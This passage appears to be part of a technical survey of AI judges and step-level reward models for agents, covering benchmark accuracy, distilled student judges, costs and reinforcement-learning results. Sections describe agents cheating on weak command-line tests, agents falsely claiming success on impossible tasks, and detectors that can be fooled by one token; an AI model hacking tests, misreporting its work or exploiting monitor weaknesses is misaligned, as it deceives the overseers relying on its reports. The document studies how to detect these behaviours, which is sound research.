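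The contents of the record affected accuracy about as much as the judge's way of reading it. TraceElephant includes the instructions and history that each agent received, while Who&When contains only what the agents wrote. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the description of the system, one-pass accuracy fell from 28% to 16%. They also estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone. People disagree even when they have full records: the first round of TraceElephant labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 for the decisive step, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Scores near 100% are therefore unrealistic on either benchmark.

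Small models gain little from reading step by step. Zheng and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On short runs, which averaged nine steps, judging the whole run in one pass was more accurate than judging step by step for six of the seven models. On runs averaging 29 steps, no model found more than 11% of the decisive steps with either method.

However, the models may detect more than their written answers show. On the short runs, Qwen 7B named the right step 11% of the time in one pass, while a probe trained on its internal activations did so 48% of the time. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark and the model had none.

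### Longer runs and more selective reading

Accuracy fell as runs got longer with every way of reading these groups tried. The five commercial models tested by Zheng and colleagues found 43–52% of decisive steps in the short runs and 25–39% in the long ones. Deng and colleagues broke down the results for GLM-5.2 by length. On runs of 11 to 32 steps, their own method, DeFA, found 45.8% of decisive steps, compared with 33.3% for the best existing method. On runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found only 17.2%, still the best of the eight methods tested.

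Early errors can be especially hard to find, because their effects appear much later. Chen and colleagues tested a judge on runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several specialists. The judge found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. It could search the record with software tools, so it didn't have to read it all at once.

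DeFA shows that a judge can do better than one-pass or step-by-step reading with a moderate number of requests. It divides a long run into segments and has the model examine each one in full, alongside summaries of the others. The model records which later steps used information from which earlier ones, lists suspicious steps, and traces how each possible error spread. In a final request, it chooses among the candidates. With GLM-5.2 on Who&When, DeFA found 52.7% of decisive steps with an average of 8.7 requests per run. ErrorProbe, which works backwards from visible symptoms, found 43.5% with 6.9 requests. Step-by-step judging with the same model found 27.2%. Deng and colleagues report the number of requests but not the tokens, so it is unclear how much the improvement costs.

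Part of DeFA's advantage comes from showing the model less at once. When the researchers turned off segmentation and gave the model the full run, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 44.6%. Removing the record of how errors spread between steps had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to about 40%, although the model still had the same candidate steps and evidence. A judge that reads short pieces therefore still needs some account of how they fit together.

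### Do extra screenshots distract the judge?

An experiment in *SeekJudge* tests more directly whether irrelevant material makes a judge less accurate. The researchers selected 123 computer-use trajectories in which a single screenshot was enough to tell whether the agent had completed the task. They always gave that screenshot to the judge, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-8B. Then they added either other screenshots from the same trajectory or random-noise images that took up the same number of tokens.

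As the real screenshots accumulated, F1 fell from 68 to 61. With noise images, it stayed level up to eight images and then rose. The drop for this model therefore came from the competing content, not the length of the input. That content made the judge more likely to accept failed runs, so precision fell from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly. This is a bad error for a training reward because it rewards the agent for work it didn't complete.

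This seems to conflict with *OSWorld-Pro*, where judges that received dozens of screenshots in one request nearly matched people on whether a step completed a subgoal, but the two tests used different models and questions. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than Qwen3-VL-8B, and in *OSWorld-Pro* the judge had to assess every step, so every screenshot was relevant to some part of the answer. The padding test asked for one verdict on the whole run and used only cases where one screenshot was enough, which favours short inputs. When the evidence is spread over several steps, leaving out screenshots could remove something the judge needs.

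The two results are compatible if large models are better at ignoring irrelevant screenshots, but neither study tested that. *OSWorld-Pro* never gave Sol the same steps with fewer surrounding screenshots, so distraction could partly explain Sol's weak scores on feasibility and progress. DeFA's results with and without segmentation suggest that large models do have some trouble with long inputs, at least in text. *OSWorld-Pro* discarded a design that used one request per step, and scoring that design would help settle the question. It sends each screenshot only once, so running it on all 305 tasks with Luna should cost little more than the $10 to $15 spent on the one-pass judge.

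## Tests of small judges trained to replace large ones

GPT-5.6 Luna judged whole trajectories on *OSWorld-Pro* for as little as three cents each, but its verdicts on whether a step made progress were close to chance. Distillation is meant to produce better verdicts at a similar price. A large judge, the teacher, labels many trajectories, and a developer trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the labels. The student only has to judge one kind of task, so it may not need most of the teacher's abilities.

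### How a developer distils a judge

*SRR-Judge* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in detail. Its judge rates the steps of agents that answer hard questions by searching the web.

Four models of different sizes first attempted 6,050 questions each, producing about 24,000 trajectories averaging just over four steps. Using several models gives the student judge a wider range of mistakes to learn from.

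DeepSeek-V3.1 then labelled every step. It rated the reasoning and the search query from 1 to 5, explained the rating and wrote an improved version of the step. The researchers ran it five times on each step, which comes to roughly 530,000 verdicts, and kept the majority rating. They discarded trajectories whose average rating conflicted with whether the final answer was right.

The researchers fine-tuned the student, an open-weight reasoning model called QwQ-32B, on the remaining labels. Only nine steps in the collection had a rating of 1, the lowest, so they made 10,000 more by pairing trajectory histories with unrelated actions. The student therefore learned the lowest rating almost entirely from artificial mistakes, which are probably easier to spot than real ones.

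A student that returns a score needs a threshold. The developer should choose it on labelled trajectories that the student hasn't trained on, preferably from different tasks, and then measure accuracy on a third set. The right threshold depends on whether the student scores whole runs or single steps, because a false positive rate that is tolerable for whole runs can mean several false alarms per run when the student scores every step.

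### Three kinds of student

Some students, including SRR-Judge and the 9-billion-parameter judge in *SeekJudge*, are small language models that write a critique and a verdict, as a large judge does. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If a step adds 1,000 tokens to the history and an 8-billion-parameter judge writes 200, judging the step takes about 19 trillion operations, provided the server has stored its computations for the earlier steps.

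An encoder with a classification layer turns the text into a list of numbers, and the final layer turns those into a score, so the judge doesn't generate any text. An encoder with 14 million parameters needs roughly 0.1 to 0.3 trillion operations to process 4,096 tokens. Encoders usually process text in both directions, so each new step changes the values for all the earlier tokens. The encoder therefore has to process everything again, but this takes little compute for a model this small.

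A developer can also take a ready-made encoder and train only the classifier on top. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes such a verifier, a four-layer network that receives sentence embeddings, the number of steps and the length of the text. Length is a risky input because, if failed runs tend to be long, the network can score well without assessing what the agent did.

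A probe needs the least additional computation, because it uses activations that the agent's model already produced while choosing its action. In *MCAIR*, this additional computation takes about eight million operations. However, activations differ between agent models, so a developer who switches models has to train a new probe.

### When the labels pay for themselves

Suppose the teacher costs $0.82 per trajectory, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on *OSWorld-Pro*, and the student costs $0.03. Labelling 10,000 trajectories costs $8,200. Each trajectory that the student judges in place of the teacher saves $0.79, so the labels pay for themselves after about 10,400 trajectories. With training costs included, the break-even number is

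(L × t + R) / (t − s)

where L is the number of labelled trajectories, t and s are the teacher's and student's prices per trajectory, and R is the cost of training.

A cheaper student hardly helps, because even one that cost nothing to run would need 10,000 trajectories to break even. The number of labels matters much more. Using five votes per label, as in *SRR-Judge*, raises the bill to $41,000 and the break-even point to about 52,000 trajectories.

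Training can be a small part of the total cost. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *WEB-SHEPHERD*, trained small judges for web agents in about 16 GPU-hours. That would cost about $19 at the $1.19 an hour they quote for renting an A100, which is a faster GPU than the one they used.

A reinforcement-learning run with 512 rollouts per update would pass 10,400 trajectories after 21 updates. But the agent changes as it trains, and the student may need new labels for behaviour missing from its training data. Another 1,000 labels would cost $820 and take about 1,000 more trajectories to repay.

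Luna already costs $0.03 without any special training, so a student is worth the $8,200 only if its verdicts are better than Luna's and cheaper than Sol's.

### Judges that write their verdicts

The judge in *WEB-SHEPHERD*, called Web-Shepherd, comes in versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It is only partly distilled, because the right answers in its training data came from human experts, who carried out 851 tasks on 50 websites. Several models proposed alternative actions, and rules removed those that might also be valid, leaving 30,960 wrong actions. GPT-4o wrote a checklist of subgoals for each task.

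When it judges an agent, Web-Shepherd first writes a checklist for the task. For each proposed action, it then writes a short assessment and marks every item as done, in progress or not done. The score is

r = (1/L) × Σ [P(yes) + 0.5 × P(in progress)]

where L is the number of items, the sum runs over all of them, and P is the probability that the model assigns to each mark. Using probabilities produces a finer score than counting completed items would.

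Kim and colleagues tested judges on 776 steps from 220 tasks. At each step, the judge scored one right action and four wrong ones, so random guessing would rank the right one first 20% of the time. The table shows how often each judge ranked the right action first when it had a reference checklist. The first three columns come from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, and the last from WebArena, a set of simulated sites.

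| Judge | New tasks | New websites | New domains | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.1% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.5% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 53.6% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 80.3% | 79.7% | 79.1% | 85.5% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 85.9% | 95.7% |

Accuracy didn't fall on unfamiliar websites. The paper's headline comparison is less fair than this table because only Web-Shepherd had a checklist. In that comparison, which used only 20 WebArena tasks, Web-Shepherd ranked the right action first at every step in 85% of tasks and GPT-4o-mini did so in 5%. With a checklist, GPT-4o-mini reached 15%.

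The benchmark may also favour a trained judge that recognises style rather than correct actions. The right actions come from people and the wrong ones from models. A model wrote the reasoning behind each human action afterwards, while the models that proposed wrong actions presumably supplied their own. A judge trained on data made in the same way could learn to recognise the resulting differences in style.

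A live test on 165 WebArena tasks avoids this problem, because all the candidate actions came from the same agent. The agent proposed five actions at each step and took the one the judge scored highest. GPT-4o-mini completed 23.6% of the tasks without a judge, 24.2% when it judged its own actions using a checklist, and 34.6% with the 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd as the judge. With GPT-4o as the agent, which hadn't supplied any of Web-Shepherd's training actions, Web-Shepherd raised success from 31.5% to 39.4%, while GPT-4o-mini as the judge lowered it to 26.7%. Kim and colleagues didn't try GPT-4o as a judge in this test, so it doesn't show whether Web-Shepherd also beats a more expensive prompted judge.

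The Web-Shepherd paper estimates that its model costs about a tenth as much as GPT-4o-mini and a hundredth as much as GPT-4o. The estimate divides a GPU's hourly rent by its measured throughput, so it assumes that the GPU is always busy. Commercial prices have also fallen since then. GPT-6 Luna's input price is a third lower than GPT-4o-mini's was.

SRR-Judge's average rating for a trajectory had a correlation of 0.48 with whether the final answer was correct, higher than its teacher's. The test measures agreement with the outcome, so some of that advantage probably comes from the filtering, which removed labels that disagreed with the outcome. The correlation doesn't show that the judge can tell good steps from bad ones within a run, because a judge could score fairly well by recognising which questions were hard.

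The researchers also used the judge during live runs to rewrite any step whose rating didn't clear a threshold of 4. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of search questions that the student hadn't trained on.

| Agent | Judge | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | Xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | None | 5.4 | 23.4 | 46.0 |
| QwQ-32B | SRR-Judge | 9.1 | 29.2 | 53.3 |
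| QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.3 | 29.1 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 7.3 | 36.5 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SRR-Judge | 14.6 | 37.8 | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | None | 20.7 | 50.5 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | SRR-Judge | 17.0 | 44.5 | 62.0 |

With QwQ-32B as the agent, the student delivered about 60% of the teacher's improvement on two benchmarks and all of it on the third. It also helped DeepSeek-R1, an agent absent from its training data. But it made DeepSeek-V3.1 worse on all three benchmarks, even though its training data included that model's trajectories, so the harm seems to come from the agent's strength rather than its unfamiliarity. The student rewrites steps as well as rating them, so the damage could come from poor rewriting by a weaker model. Zhang, Dong and colleagues didn't test a version that only asked the agent to try again, which would help separate the effects of rating and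 rewriting.

They didn't measure cost either. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, so a 32-billion-parameter student may save much less computation than the difference in size suggests.

### A reward-hacking detector that runs on a laptop

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) tested a student model more than 2,000 times smaller than SRR-Judge. The student was meant to detect agents that pass a task's automatic tests without doing the task properly.

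Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) had collected the trajectories for *Terminal Wrench* by asking three frontier models to cheat on 331 command-line tasks with weak tests. A language model identified 3,632 hacks, and another 2,352 honest solutions came from agents that were not asked to cheat. Agents asked to cheat tend to mention the request, so the researchers deleted it from the hacks and had a language model rewrite the agents' comments without references to hacking, leaving the commands and their outputs unchanged. GPT-5.4 then judged each trajectory, giving it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

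Belenky and colleagues dropped 1,246 of the rewritten hacks because the agent still mentioned its assignment. They also added 2,376 trajectories from agents that had received the request but either solved the task honestly or failed. The encoder has 14 million parameters and trained for 15 hours on a laptop. All trajectories for a given task went into the same data split, so the encoder had not seen the test tasks during training.

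For each pair of trajectories i and j, training minimises

(‖f(τ_i) − f(τ_j)‖ − (2/3) × ‖R_i − R_j‖₁)²

Here f(τ) is the list of 128 numbers that the encoder produces for a trajectory τ, and R holds three yes-or-no labels: whether the tests passed, whether the agent hacked them, and whether it had received the request. The term ‖R_i − R_j‖₁ counts the labels on which trajectories i and j differ. Training therefore places trajectories with the same labels close together and moves others apart. A simple classifier then estimates the probability of a hack from the 128 numbers.

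The results use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean trajectory. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | AUC | Hacks caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 442 trajectories | 0.951 | 71% |
| Encoder, same 442 | 0.965 | 91% |
| Encoder, all 690 test trajectories | 0.947 | 83% |
| Encoder, agent's comments removed | 0.621 | 9% |
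| Encoder retrained without comments | 0.763 | 23% |

The paper's main comparison, 0.947 against 0.951, uses different test sets. On the same trajectories, the encoder did better than the judge. The other 248 trajectories come from agents that received the request but didn't hack. GPT-5.4 gave these a median suspicion score of 0.94, compared with 0.05 for ordinary honest runs. The researchers left them out of GPT-5.4's test because the agents' reasoning does contain suspicious material, but a developer who wants to know whether an agent actually cheated would count these high scores as false alarms.

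Belenky and colleagues estimate that the encoder costs between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth as much as the judge, but they call this figure rough and didn't measure it. They compare the list price of an API call, about one cent, with the cost of the electricity a laptop uses in a tenth of a second. The API price also has to cover hardware and staff. If the developer instead rented a GPU at $1.19 an hour for that tenth of a second, the encoder would still be about 300 times cheaper than the judge.

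But the labels and scores cover whole trajectories, so the encoder can't replace a step judge as it stands. The researchers estimated each action's influence by deleting it and measuring the change in score. More than half of the total influence came from the first fifth of the trajectory, where agents often inspect the tests before exploiting them. Part of this pattern may come from cutting off the end of trajectories, because the encoder accepts at most 4,096 tokens and the researchers put a typical trajectory at about 10,000. An influential action also isn't necessarily a wrong one, since reading a test file can be legitimate.

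A more serious doubt is that the encoder could score well by recognising the rewriting model's style. That model had rewritten every hack in the training and test data, while every clean trajectory kept its original text. The paper doesn't include the direct check, which would be to rewrite the clean trajectories too and see whether their scores rise.

The encoder trained without comments still scored 0.763, and the rewriting hadn't changed the commands it relied on, so the actions contain some real evidence of hacking. GPT-5.4 scored 0.951 without any training on these labels, which suggests that the comments contain real evidence too. In another test, Claude Haiku rewrote the comments from 30 detected hacks in neutral language, and the encoder still caught 23 of the hacks. The encoder could still have been detecting the rewriting, because the new comments also came from a model.

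The drop to 0.621 without comments fits either explanation. GPT-5.4 appears far more robust, with an AUC of 0.917 on hacks without comments. However, Bercovich and colleagues removed comments only from the hacks and left the clean trajectories intact, so the missing text could have made the hacks easier to detect.

The encoder is also easy to fool. Changing one token in an artificial sequence raised its estimated probability of a hack from 0.3% to 88%. If the encoder supplied a training reward, the agent could learn to exploit such weaknesses. All the data came from the same three agent models working at a command line, so there is no evidence on other agents or tools.

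### Probes on the agent's activations

The probes in *MCAIR* look for final reports that claim success when the agent hasn't completed the task. The researchers built tasks that couldn't succeed, for example because a required file didn't exist, and had people rather than a large judge label whether each report admitted the failure. A cheap judge might have been enough for the labeling, since GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human labels on 96.6% of 584 reports when it was told that the tasks were impossible.

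At step t, the probe receives

z_t = [h_1 ; weighted mean of h_{t−k} to h_{t−1} ; h_t]

where h is the list of activations from one layer of the agent's model at each step, k is two or three, and later steps have more weight in the mean. A logistic regression turns z_t into a risk between 0 and 1. The first step is there because it reflects what the user asked for.

On three open-weight agents with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the probes reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with about 0.83 to 0.84 for DeepSeek-V3.2, the better of two prompted judges. But the dataset's design may account for much of this difference. All the false reports came from the impossible tasks, while 63% of the faithful ones came from a separate set of solvable tasks. A probe that only detected which set a task came from, and scored reports on the impossible tasks at random, would have an AUC of about 0.82.

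The transfer tests gave mixed results. When the researchers trained on two styles of system prompt and tested on a third, AUC stayed at about 0.90 or above. When they left web-retrieval tasks out of training, the AUC of the probe for Qwen3-8B fell to 0.498, which is chance level. Adding four labelled examples for each combination of prompt style and outcome raised it to 0.842. A developer can adapt a probe with few labelled examples, but has to know that the agent has begun a new kind of task.

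The probe scores every step, but the labels describe only the final report. On average, its risk scores were higher in unfaithful runs well before the end, though this doesn't show that the probe can identify the step where something went wrong.

In a live experiment, a risk score above 0.5 made the agent stop and check its claims against the evidence. With a system prompt that pressed the agent to finish, these checks reduced false reports from 80.9% to 19.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.9% to 18.4% for Gemma3-12B. Instructing the agents to be honest instead reduced the rates to 33.1% and 37.7%. The checks also cut total token use by 33% and 21%, because agents gave up sooner. Because every task was impossible, though, the experiment couldn't measure how often a false alarm would make an agent abandon a task it could have finished. In the detection tests, about a quarter of the probes' alarms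 were false.

### Labels from outcomes

Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to estimate step values without a teacher's verdicts. They had an agent explore many continuations from points along its trajectory, then labelled each point with the average final reward of its continuations. This avoids paying a teacher for labels but requires running the agent many more times. It works only where the environment can return to an earlier state and score the result. The trained model has a layer that outputs a number, so it doesn't need to generate a written verdict.

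The student model was trained on three tasks: shopping on a website, and household chores and science experiments in simulated worlds. Xia and colleagues then used it to choose the best of five attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama agent on those tasks and six new ones. The agent's average score rose from 52.7 to 61.5, with gains on five of the six new tasks. When the same Llama model was the judge, without training for that role, the average was 52.1. When the student model chose among partial attempts after each step instead, the average reached 63.3. A version trained on about 4,000 labelled points instead of roughly 48,000 still reached 57.6, so a developer may be able to start with far fewer labels.

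Removing the agent's written reasoning lowered the average only from 61.5 to 61.1, a much smaller effect than on the reward-hacking encoder. This may be because the agent's actions often show progress towards a goal, whereas a hack can look like ordinary work unless the agent's reasoning reveals it.

The student had learned only from the 8-billion-parameter agent, but it raised the average score of all five other agents tested. The largest gain, 12.6 points, went to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so a student can sometimes help a much stronger agent, although SRR-Judge did not help DeepSeek-V3.1. But with Qwen2.5-14B as the agent, choosing among five attempts cut the score on a set of database-query tasks from 80.0 to 48.3, even though the agent's average over all nine tasks rose by 7.2 points.

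## Training runs that use step verdicts as reward

Training needs far more verdicts than picking the best of a few attempts. In reinforcement learning, the developer updates the policy after each batch of rollouts, often hundreds of times. If a batch contains 64 tasks with 8 rollouts each, and every rollout has 100 steps, the judge must give 51,200 verdicts per update. Per-step prices in *OSWorld-Pro* range from about 0.06 cents to about 1.5 cents, so judging one update would cost between $29 and $760, and judging a run of 300 updates would cost between $8,700 and $228,000.

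The reward is imperfect at either price. The cheapest judge's progress verdicts were close to chance, and both prices are for one-pass judging, in which the judge sees how the run ended before it scores the early steps. Seeing the ending is acceptable in ordinary training but not in MONA, where approval has to be a prediction.

Researchers who trained policies on step verdicts kept the cost down by running small judges on their own servers and using short tasks. Others replaced the judge with a score calculated from models they already had.

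### A 9-billion-parameter judge for computer-use agents

The judge in *SeekJudge* replaces most screenshots with a text timeline, so it never reads more than two images at once. For each step, the model compares the screenshots before and after the action and describes the change in a few lines. It also identifies what the action hit, because a click at coordinates (128, 453) is hard to interpret without the screen. The model then reads the timeline and decides whether it has enough evidence for a verdict. If not, it picks one screenshot, writes a specific question about it, and answers it in a separate request containing only that image. It can repeat this for up to eight rounds.

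For a trajectory with 52 images, the largest single request was about 12,000 tokens. CUAJudge, an earlier judge that reads many screenshots together, needed about 80,000.

The judge gives the whole trajectory seven scores, such as how much of the task the agent completed, and assigns each step one of nine classes. The classes include milestones that complete a subgoal, neutral steps, detours, and wrong actions that later steps build on. Some classes depend on what happens later, so the judge assigns them only after the run ends.

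The researchers distilled this judge from two teacher models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash. The teachers judged trajectories from 10,905 tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the outputs. Fine-tuning took 41 hours on eight GPUs. People labelled only about 20 trajectories, to tune the teachers' instructions.

To measure accuracy, the researchers had people label 5,634 steps in 278 other trajectories, and these labelers marked about 500 of the steps as wrong. A version of the judge that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash reached a step F1 of 45.7. The 9-billion-parameter student reached 38.0, and an untrained 8-billion-parameter model using the same procedure reached 27.3. The student's newer base model may account for part of its lead over the untrained model.

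An F1 of 38.0 is low for a training reward. The student model missed two-thirds of the wrong steps, and more than half of the steps it flagged were correct. It probably does better on ordinary runs, because the researchers deliberately kept trajectories that the large models were unsure about.

### Results of training with SeekJudge

The researchers trained their policies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy attempts the same task several times, here eight, and each rollout gets an advantage:

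advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the actions in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely. The reward for rollout i was

R_i = S_i + (2/N_i) × Σ s_{i,k}

where S_i is the score for the whole trajectory, N_i is the number of steps, and s_{i,k} is the score for step k. Step scores range from −0.15 for a wrong action to +0.15 for a milestone. Taking their average prevents the agent from earning more by taking extra steps. But every step in a rollout still gets the same advantage, so the step verdicts only help to rank the eight rollouts. They don't tell the policy which of its actions were good.

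The tasks came from three areas of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks: the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress, and the operating system. OSWorld checks results with hand-written scripts, which gave the researchers a conventional reward for comparison. They trained two policies separately in each area, for 75 updates. The scripts measured the average success rates on test tasks shown in the table. OS-Themis is another model-based judge.

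| Reward used in training | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written scripts | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |

SeekJudge beat the scripts by an average of 3.3 points, even though the scripts also measured success. The reported standard error of 1.15 points reflects variation between repeated runs but not the choice of tasks. Each area had only 12 to 24 training tasks and 12 to 23 test tasks, so one task is worth about eight points in the smallest test set.

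The scripts did produce higher success on the training tasks, 56.2% against 48.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B, so the policies trained with them may have overfitted to those tasks. The difference may also arise because pass-or-fail rewards provide no learning signal when all eight rollouts fail, while a continuous score can still rank them. But in Impress, a pass-or-fail version of SeekJudge also beat the scripts, by 35.9% to 30.4%, so finer scoring can't be the whole explanation.

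The judge's reward wasn't fully independent of the scripts, because the researchers had fitted the small regression model that combined the trajectory scores into S_i to about 1,000 rollouts labelled by the scripts. With a regression fitted to other data, test success for UI-TARS in Impress fell from 38.8% to 36.5%, still well above the 30.4% it reached with the scripts' reward.

Adding step scores to the continuous trajectory score raised test success in that setting from 33.6% to 38.8%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from comparing single runs of one policy in one area. Repeated runs had a standard deviation of about two points, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of almost three points. The 2.9-point lead over the pass-or-fail version could easily be chance.

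An additional experiment used the step verdicts more directly, by adding each step's own score to the reward for that step:

R_{i,k} = R_i + 2 × s_{i,k}

Rewarding each action with its own step's score is much closer to the intended use of a step judge, but it didn't help consistently. Compared with the shared reward, it changed test success by −10.0 to +10.3 points across the six combinations of policy and area, with an average drop of 1.6 points. The judge's low step accuracy may be the reason. Errors partly cancel when the reward averages over a whole trajectory, but a wrong score for one step becomes the reward for that action. Training with a more accurate judge would test this explanation, but the researchers tried only their own.

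The descriptions in the timeline don't depend on later actions, so the server can write them while the environment carries out the next action and the policy's GPUs are idle. Running the judge alongside the agent in this way cut the overhead, which is mostly waiting for the judge, from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction. The total time per round fell by only 17%, from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds, because the agent and the environment took up most of it.

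These runs were also small compared with the example of 51,200 verdicts. Each update used 64 rollouts of at most 15 steps, so it needed at most 960 step verdicts.

### Moving credit within successful runs

A judge's mistakes do less damage if its verdicts can't change the total reward. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The outcome reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. A judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then assessed whether each search round had found new, relevant evidence and whether the agent had reasoned correctly from what it knew. A round counted only if it met both criteria.

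The method, CW-GRPO, uses these verdicts to divide up the advantage from ordinary GRPO:

A_t = A × c_t × (T − 1)

Here A is the advantage of the whole rollout, T − 1 is the number of search rounds, and the weights c_t add up to 1. In a successful run, the rounds that counted share the weight equally and the others get none. If two of four rounds counted, the policy learns from those two at double strength and not at all from the other two.

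In a failed run, every round gets the same weight. Wang and colleagues argue that it is often impossible to tell which round caused the failure, since a search that finds nothing may still have been a sensible attempt. Equal weighting also limits the cost of judging, because developers need verdicts only for successful runs.

With the judge's step rewards, the average score rose from 29.9% under plain GRPO to 31.4% for an 8-billion-parameter policy, and from 21.0% to 22.3% for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. The test had 400 questions with four attempts at each, so the larger gain amounts to about six questions. With only one of the judge's two questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 29.2% or 28.6%, depending on the question, which is slightly worse than with no judge. Differences this small could be noise, but they suggest that a poorly specified step reward may be worse than no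 step reward.

The judge had agreed with human labels on about 96% of 97 search rounds, far above SeekJudge's accuracy on computer-use steps. But whether a search found new evidence is a fairly narrow question, and the researchers revised the judge's instructions during this calibration, so the figure may be optimistic.

Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, one of them reserved for the judge, compared with 8.8 hours on four GPUs without the judge. That is 33% more time and 66% more GPU-hours. The judge's GPU accounted for half of the additional GPU-hours. The other half came from the four training GPUs being in use for 2.9 hours longer, presumably in large part because they were waiting for verdicts. Overlapping judging with training, as in *SeekJudge*, might recover some of that time. The agents took at most ten rounds per question, so the split could be quite different for longer tasks.

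### A probe as the reward

The largest reported saving comes from a training run in which probes replaced a judge that would have needed to search the web. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to correct or retract false claims in its own long answers. Checking these claims poses a similar cost problem to judging agent steps, because one answer contains about 60 of them.

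The researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, grade corrections and retractions. They then trained probes to predict those grades from the original Gemma model's internal activations. During reinforcement learning, the probe's score was the main part of the reward, multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings for legibility and relevance.

Calculating the rewards for the first 300 updates cost about $3,818. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. The lower figure excludes the cost of Gemini's original labels, which a full comparison would include.

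The resulting system made 58% fewer false claims, but only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the policy becoming more accurate. The rest came from a correction process that also runs when the model is in use. It detects suspicious claims with other probes, has the policy write 32 possible corrections, and inserts the best one into the answer. The untrained model made roughly 31% fewer false claims with the same detection and inserted corrections, but without the choice among 32.

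A policy might learn to fool a probe by changing its own activations. Prasad and colleagues prevented this by always running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy could influence the score only through its text. They found no sign that the policy had gamed the reward by making fewer claims. It averaged 63.6 claims per answer before training and 63.4 after. However, Gemini provided both the training labels and the final grades, so the evaluation would not reveal whether the probes had learned some of Gemini's mistakes.

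### Scores that need no judge call

A developer can also get step scores from models that ordinary training already produces. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare the policy after reinforcement learning with its reference model, usually the version from before that training. Their score, progress advantage, is

A(s, a) = β × log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

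where π(a|s) is the probability that the trained policy takes action a in situation s, π_ref(a|s) is the same probability for the reference model, and β is a positive constant. If training raised an action's probability from 10% to 40%, the logarithm is 1.39. If training lowered it to 2.5%, the logarithm is −1.39.

The formula follows from the way developers usually train language models. To keep the policy from drifting too far, many methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In each situation, they maximise

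Σ_a π(a|s) × [Q(s, a) − β × log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))]

where Q(s, a) is the expected future reward, net of later penalties, after taking action a. The policy that maximises this is

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

where V(s) is the value of the situation under the best policy, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by π_ref and taking the logarithm gives Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than the policy's typical choice. This works even when the environment responds unpredictably, because Q already averages over the possible responses. But it is exact only if training has found the best possible policy, which Oh and colleagues acknowledge is almost impossible to check.

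Calculating the score requires the reference model to process the trajectory once, without generating anything. The trained policy has to do the same unless the developer saved its token probabilities during the run. This takes little compute, but it requires access to both models and their token probabilities, which customers of a commercial API usually can't get. Even developers of open-weight models rarely publish the exact reference model. In a test on the puzzle game Sokoban, using the score to choose among 128 attempts found a successful one for every puzzle when the score was calculated with the true reference model. With a public base model as a substitute, this method was only 4.1 points better than choosing at random.

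Oh and colleagues used the score to choose one of eight runs on four agent benchmarks. Average success rose from 33.1% for a random choice to 38.8% with Gemma4-4B, and from 54.7% to 62.1% with Qwen3.5-9B. Perfect choices would have reached 45.4% and 67.5%. The score also predicted which customer-service runs would succeed. It beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge for three of the four agents on airline tasks, but Sonnet did better for three on retail tasks.

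None of these tests used progress advantage as a training reward. Doing so would reinforce any hack that earlier training rewarded, because the score is high for whatever that training made more likely.

Another approach is to train a value model to learn step values from the results of rollouts, as *AgentRM* did. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) used this approach for agents that do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game. Choudhury let the agent play many games and labelled each action with the average final reward, discounted for delay, of the rollouts that included it. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to predict these labels. The policy, also with 3 billion parameters, then learned to choose actions with high predicted values while staying close to its previous version. The process then repeated with new rollouts.

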